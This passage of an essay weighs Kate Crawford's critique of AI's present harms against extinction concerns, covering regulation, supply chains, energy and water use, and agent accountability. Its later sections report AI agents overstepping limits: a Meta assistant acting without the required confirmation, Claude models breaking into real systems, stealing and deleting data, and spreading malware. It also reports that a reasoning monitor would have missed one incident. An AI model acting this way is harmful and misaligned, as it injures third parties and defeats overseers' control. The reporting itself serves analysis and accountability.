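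The experiments and these trends don't measure who gets to meet senators or how research money is divided among problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise finds that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' agendas. Crawford's claim is more plausible for those effects. By Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, existential risk had reached "tables in the White House and 10 Downing Street", in the words of *Big bang, low bar*. Three of the summit's four round-table discussions on risk covered subjects connected with catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with the more immediate harms.

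*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, which Müller and Spielkamp wrote for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. The foundation also paid for a fellow to work in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's discussions of AI policy. The fellowship shows access, but it does not show that Heinrich neglected anything as a result.

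Müller and Spielkamp also offer a reason why attention to extinction might crowd out everything else. Some philosophers hold that people who might live in the far future count as much as people alive now. Multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by trillions of future lives gives an expected loss large enough to outweigh any present injustice. This is a serious objection to that way of setting priorities, but the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on counting future lives. If Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate is right, the expected number of deaths among people already alive is about 800 million. If the true probability is close to zero, even modest spending on the risk is a waste. So the dispute about distraction depends largely on how likely the disaster is, which can't be settled by counting headlines or grants.

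Attention to extinction has also fluctuated. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on and was using AI to plan children's birthday parties. By September the fear had returned. That month, Barrett attended a meeting where a New Jersey congresswoman's constituents asked her about machines taking over the world, and also about data centres and the resources they consume. Barrett calls the executives' warnings misdirection, but at this meeting they had not distracted his neighbours from AI's present harms.

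### Does the fear of catastrophe weaken regulation?

AI Now thinks talk of extinction serves the industry and hides present harms. It says the race to AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" about the AI people already use. It also argues that fear of dangerous AI in Chinese hands leads to export controls, which hold back foreign rivals but impose no duties on American laboratories towards their own users or workers.

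Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, suspects a more deliberate strategy. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she called the companies' approach "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to make regulators serve the industry they oversee. Her suspicion has some basis, since Altman proposed to the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Licensing can protect large companies from smaller competitors that can't afford the lawyers.

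But in private, OpenAI pressed European officials to soften the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, according to TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (June 2023). In a paper it sent them in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. That label would have brought strict duties on safety and transparency. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk.

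This is good evidence that a company can call for regulation in public and resist it in private. But it does little to show that OpenAI used talk of extinction to resist regulation, because it told the officials that its product was fairly safe. Crawford said in Melbourne that technology companies based in Europe had watered the Act down again in the last months before it passed. She did not name them, but the French company Mistral lobbied prominently, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said he does not believe in AGI. Playing down the danger seems to have helped companies more than talking about extinction did.

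Swoboda and colleagues point out that in California, too, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms in 2024 but vetoed a major bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He said the vetoed bill could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller systems, which might be just as dangerous.

Since then, though, three states have passed laws that bind the companies and are based largely on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its list of possible causes includes the one Bostrom fears, a model that escapes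 its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

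These laws count against the claim that fear of catastrophe only helps companies avoid regulation. They also don't look much like the capture Gebru describes, because their main duties fall on the biggest developers and spare small competitors. But the laws are fairly gentle, since companies write their own safety frameworks and New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for the law to apply. The laws also do little about most of the harms on Crawford's list, such as low pay for the workers who label data, or the water that data centres use.

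Some of their provisions would still be useful to her. Whistleblower protection helps an employee who has found discrimination in a product if that discrimination is illegal, and outside auditors can notice a company's false claims about itself more easily than the public can. Barrett recalls that in July 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems. The hack was a present harm, with a victim and a company to hold responsible, and also a small example of what people who fear losing control of AI had warned about.

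## What does she want people to look at instead, and how has that changed?

In 2016 Crawford wanted people to worry about biased software, such as risk scores in American courts, before they worried about superintelligence. By 2018 she was tracing the mines, workers and data behind a single smart speaker. In 2026 she was asking who is responsible for AI agents that act without close supervision.

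Her interest in bias led her to study the datasets that developers use to train AI. One was ImageNet, 14 million pictures from the web that crowd workers had sorted into about 20,000 categories. Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen found photographs of ordinary people under labels such as "alcoholic" and "kleptomaniac". Her Knowing Machines group later examined LAION-5B, 5 billion captioned images used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Its largest source was the shopping platform Shopify. In her State Library Victoria lecture, Crawford said that users of those generators are therefore "seeing through the eyes of a shopping site".

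Crawford came to doubt that collecting better data was enough to fix biased data because of what happened with facial recognition. After Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that it made more mistakes on darker skin, companies set out to photograph more dark-skinned people, some of whom didn't know what the pictures were for. The better software improved the surveillance that relied on it, but the people photographed still had no say over how anyone used it.

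### One Amazon Echo

*Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018) widened the subject to everything that AI is made from. Crawford and Vladan Joler, an artist and professor at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia, drew a huge diagram that traces one Amazon Echo from the ore in the ground to the electronics dump. The accompanying essay begins with a woman who carries a sleeping child into a room and asks Alexa, the Echo's voice assistant, to turn on the hall lights. Crawford and Joler argue that even this small request depends on extracting natural resources, human labour and data.

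Their main example of a resource is lithium for batteries, which companies extract from salt flats in Bolivia, Chile and Argentina. For labour, they cite Amnesty International's research on cobalt miners in Congo, some as young as seven, who earned about a dollar a day in dangerous conditions. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, was gaining $275 million a day in early 2018, and a child in the mines would need more than 700,000 years to earn that much. (Most of his gain was a rise in the value of his shares, so the two figures are not quite comparable.) The data comes from the woman in the room, whose voice commands Amazon keeps and uses to improve Alexa. When a customer has to repeat a question, the company can see where the software failed. Crawford and Joler call the woman "a consumer, a resource, a worker, and a product".

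Much of this map would apply equally well to a phone or a television. The Echo plugs into the wall and needs a battery only if the owner adds a portable base, so lithium and cobalt are odd materials to associate with it. Crawford and Joler also compare the resources behind a voice command with the effort of flicking a switch, which attributes to one request the resources of a network that serves millions of people. The use of customers' speech as training material is much more specific to AI.

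They are more convincing about how hard it is to find out where anything comes from. Intel has more than 19,000 suppliers and took over four years to make sure its processors contained no tantalum from Congo. A customer cannot do this for an Echo, and a regulator probably cannot either unless the law makes companies disclose their suppliers.

Generative AI has added another kind of hidden work. Crawford told Topol that contract workers for OpenAI in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour reading accounts of murder and suicide to help make its products safer. She said that such workers were often forbidden to discuss the job even with their families, and that some were suing or trying to form unions.

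### Energy and water

In Melbourne in December 2024, Crawford gave three figures for AI's environmental impact. She said that a question to ChatGPT used 15 times as much energy as a web search, and that an exchange of about 20 messages used half a litre of water. She also said that Google's data centre in The Dalles, Oregon, used 29 per cent of the city's water.

The best evidence on the first two comes from Google, which has an obvious interest in the answer but can measure its own use directly. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. They counted the AI chips, the ordinary processors beside them, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and the building's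 cooling and power systems.

Crawford's figure of 15 times the energy of a web search was reasonable when she gave it, but it went out of date within months. Such comparisons usually start from 0.3 watt-hours per search, a figure Google published in 2009. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used per Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, or some 26 times the figure for a search. By the same standard, a Gemini prompt in 2025 used slightly less energy than a search.

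Her water figure works out at 25 millilitres per message, nearly 100 times Google's figure for a prompt, partly because the two figures cover different things. Hers comes from an estimate by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, who modelled GPT-3, a system from 2020, and included the water that power stations use to generate electricity. Google counted only the water that cools its data centres. It also left out the training of models and, as Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) pointed out, the making of images and video. Google's figure is also a median, so it describes the typical prompt, while a small number of very demanding prompts use a disproportionate share of the energy.

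Electricity use looks different when measured in total rather than per prompt. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and expects them to use about 950 in 2030 (IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Data centres' electricity demand rose 17 per cent in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3 per cent (IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). Demand from AI-focused data centres rose 50 per cent.

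Yet the IEA also estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Total use can still rise because it also depends on how many tasks people run and what kind. The major AI providers reported three times as many active users in a year. People are also moving to heavier tasks, such as making videos or running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. Suppose a person who sent a text prompt last year now gives an agent a job that is 500 times as demanding. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the job still uses 50 times as much energy as last year's prompt. Efficiency can itself increase use by making computing cheaper, an effect the economist William Stanley Jevons observed with coal in 1865.

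Crawford therefore chose an unhelpful unit when she measured AI's energy use per question. At Google's figure for electricity per prompt, a billion Gemini prompts a day would use less than 0.02 per cent of data centres' annual electricity consumption. Someone who stops asking a chatbot for recipes saves almost no electricity.

She also exaggerated generative AI's total resource use when she called it "one of the most resource intensive planetary structures" humans have made. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres of every kind used about 1.7 per cent, and air conditioning uses several times as much.

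The Dalles is her best example, because water shortages are local and a small share of the world's water can be a large share of a town's. Her 29 per cent figure is for 2021, and the city released it only after a legal fight with a newspaper over whether Google's water use was a trade secret. More efficient prompts don't help residents if Google uses the savings to serve more prompts from the same site. Elsworth and colleagues write that Google's new data centres in places short of water will normally use air cooling. That would protect the water supply, but air cooling generally uses more electricity than water cooling. The effect on power bills also varies by place. The IEA thinks data centres need not raise electricity prices, but may do so where they are built faster than new power stations and grid connections.

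### Her job at Microsoft

The Riverside researchers based their estimate on Microsoft's American data centres, a detail Crawford left out in Melbourne. She was working for Microsoft Research at the time, and critics could reasonably wonder whether the job affects what she says.

When Topol raised the conflict, Crawford acknowledged that Microsoft was at the leading edge of the change she was criticising, but argued that outspoken researchers inside the industry can help keep it honest. She brought up Google's dismissal of Gebru and others, and hoped companies had learned from it.

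There is little sign that Microsoft has silenced her. She signed the 2021 paper that criticised Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and she told the Melbourne audience that the company's water use had jumped. Her most memorable bad examples come from other companies, such as Amazon's Echo and the Google search summary that recommended putting glue on pizza, but Microsoft doesn't make the Echo, and outsiders can't know what an employee decides not to write. Gebru's case also weakens Crawford's answer, because it shows that a company can tolerate a critic for years and then stop.

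Crawford often tells audiences to "follow the money", so she should expect them to ask who pays her. Her hosts in Melbourne mentioned her Microsoft job when they introduced her, but Ahmed's report on her March 2026 talk in Barcelona gave only her university post. Disclosure is the right remedy for a possible conflict of interest, and readers can check the water and energy figures no matter who quotes them.

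### Who answers for an agent?

Crawford's next large work with Joler, *Calculating Empires*, moved from the supply chain to history. The 24-metre mural took four years to make and covers 1500 to 2025, from the printing press to deepfakes. It includes the quipu, the knotted cords on which Andean officials kept records. She told the magazine Renewable Matter that seeing how past empires calculated might help visitors work out the costs of today's "technological empires". The mural illustrates her point that people with power usually write the rules for a new technology, though it can't prove that an AI company will behave like the British Empire.

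The mural was on show in Barcelona when Crawford spoke there at the Mobile World Congress, a huge annual technology fair. She told the industry audience that AI agents mattered so much at that moment because "the standards are not yet set". One of her examples was an accident at Meta. A director in its superintelligence laboratory had tried an AI assistant on a small set of emails, with an instruction to check with her before acting, and this worked. When the director gave the assistant access to her full inbox, it acted without checking.

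Crawford calls the larger problem accountability laundering. The designer of an agent, the company that deploys it, the business customer and the user each point to somebody else, and nobody bears responsibility. The phrase caught on at the fair, and Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, nominated it for Words of the Year. It updates her older complaint about enchanted determinism, which let developers excuse a harmful decision because nobody understood the system. With agents, they can also say that somebody else made the decision. She wants "accountability forensics", systems that trace where each decision was made, and she expects regulators to demand a clear chain of responsibility.

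She asked what the red lines should be for agents on the battlefield, where the question is most urgent. Ahmed connects this with reports that AI was speeding up the bombing of Iran by shortening the time between choosing a target and striking it. An officer who has seconds to approve a strike may be formally responsible for it without having any real chance to refuse. Crawford also warned that agents which can read drafts, deleted pictures and recorded conversations would upend privacy.

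In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems. An outside partner had built cybersecurity exercises that asked a model to attack a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database.

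These were present harms with real victims, and Anthropic and the partner could easily have each left responsibility to the other. In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for simulations. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model generally carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames two kinds of misalignment: reasoning biased towards continuing, and a reckless willingness to do harm to finish a task.

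People who fear losing control of AI have long warned about capable systems that pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted, and the incidents were a limited case of this. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything, and one model stopped its attack when it worked out that its surroundings were real. But in a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30 per cent of the time.

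Crawford's question about responsibility is necessary here because retraining the model would not settle who should compensate the victims. But it doesn't cover everything, since finding out who left the connection open would not explain why the model kept going. Her forensics could also fail if investigators rely on a model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads this reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. Investigators will need records of what an agent did that don't depend on the agent's own account.

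### What she wants done

Most of Crawford's remedies predate her interest in agents. In her 2023 interview with Issues in Science and Technology, she recommended algorithmic impact assessments, which Canada and Australia were already using. Before a government buys an AI system for welfare or healthcare, say, officials test it and ask the people it would affect whether they want it at all. She also wanted companies to let outsiders test their systems under controlled conditions, without having to publish the code. She had once thought that existing regulators might be able to handle AI, but was starting to favour a specialised agency like those that check aircraft and medicines. In Melbourne she also called for compulsory disclosure of the resources AI uses, and absolute limits on how much energy and water it uses.

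People worried about extinction want many of the same things as Crawford. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter also called for new regulators dedicated to AI, outside audits, and liability for the harm AI causes. Crawford could have endorsed all three. Even her proposed limits on energy use might appeal to supporters of a pause, because a strict enough limit would slow the training of larger models.

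The two camps differ more over what should trigger a test. For people worried about extinction, it is mainly what a model can do, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a weapon, and they want to know this before its release. Crawford also wants regulators to examine the technology, but she gives more weight to where people use it. The same model may be harmless in a word processor and dangerous in a bail hearing. Anthropic's incidents support testing what a model can do before release, since the damage occurred during testing, before any hospital or court was involved. A medical experiment that Crawford described to Topol supports looking at how people use it. About 450 clinicians diagnosed patients with the help of AI. A good model made them slightly more accurate, but a biased one made them much less accurate than usual, because people tend to trust a machine's advice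 over their own judgement. Testing the model alone would not have measured that effect.

She also wants people to be able to refuse AI. In 2023 she said that some systems have such serious drawbacks that a society should decline to use them, and she called refusal a muscle that people had forgotten to exercise. Her favourite example is the Hollywood strikes of 2023. Writers won a rule that studios can't make them use AI, and actors won rights to consent and payment when studios make digital copies of them. Both groups negotiated terms for AI's use rather than a ban. They could do this because they had unions and studios needed them, which gave them much more bargaining power than the Kenyan data workers have.

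In *Welcome to the Psychopolitics of AI*, an undated essay published by the fashion house Miu Miu, Crawford is gloomier about refusal. She writes that it "can feel remarkably ineffective" now that AI summaries turn up in every search and companies have already taken people's work for training. She also describes a new harm, in which AI gives each user a separate, flattering version of reality until people grow too tired to care what is true and can no longer act together. In response, she recommends in-jokes, one-off creations and small networks like those that passed banned writing around the Soviet Union. The essay offers no evidence that chatbots have this much power over people's minds, and in places it comes close to the enchanted view of AI that she criticises in others.

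Crawford welcomes some AI. In Melbourne she called DeepMind's work on protein folding extraordinary, and approved of AI in astronomy and weather forecasting. She said she was more comfortable the further a system was from social systems, such as courts and hospitals, where the data already reflects unequal treatment. That is a sensible way to judge where bias will turn up, but it works poorly for catastrophic risk. A model that designs proteins has nothing to do with policing or bail, yet people worried about catastrophic risk would want to test it early, in case someone used it to help make a biological weapon.
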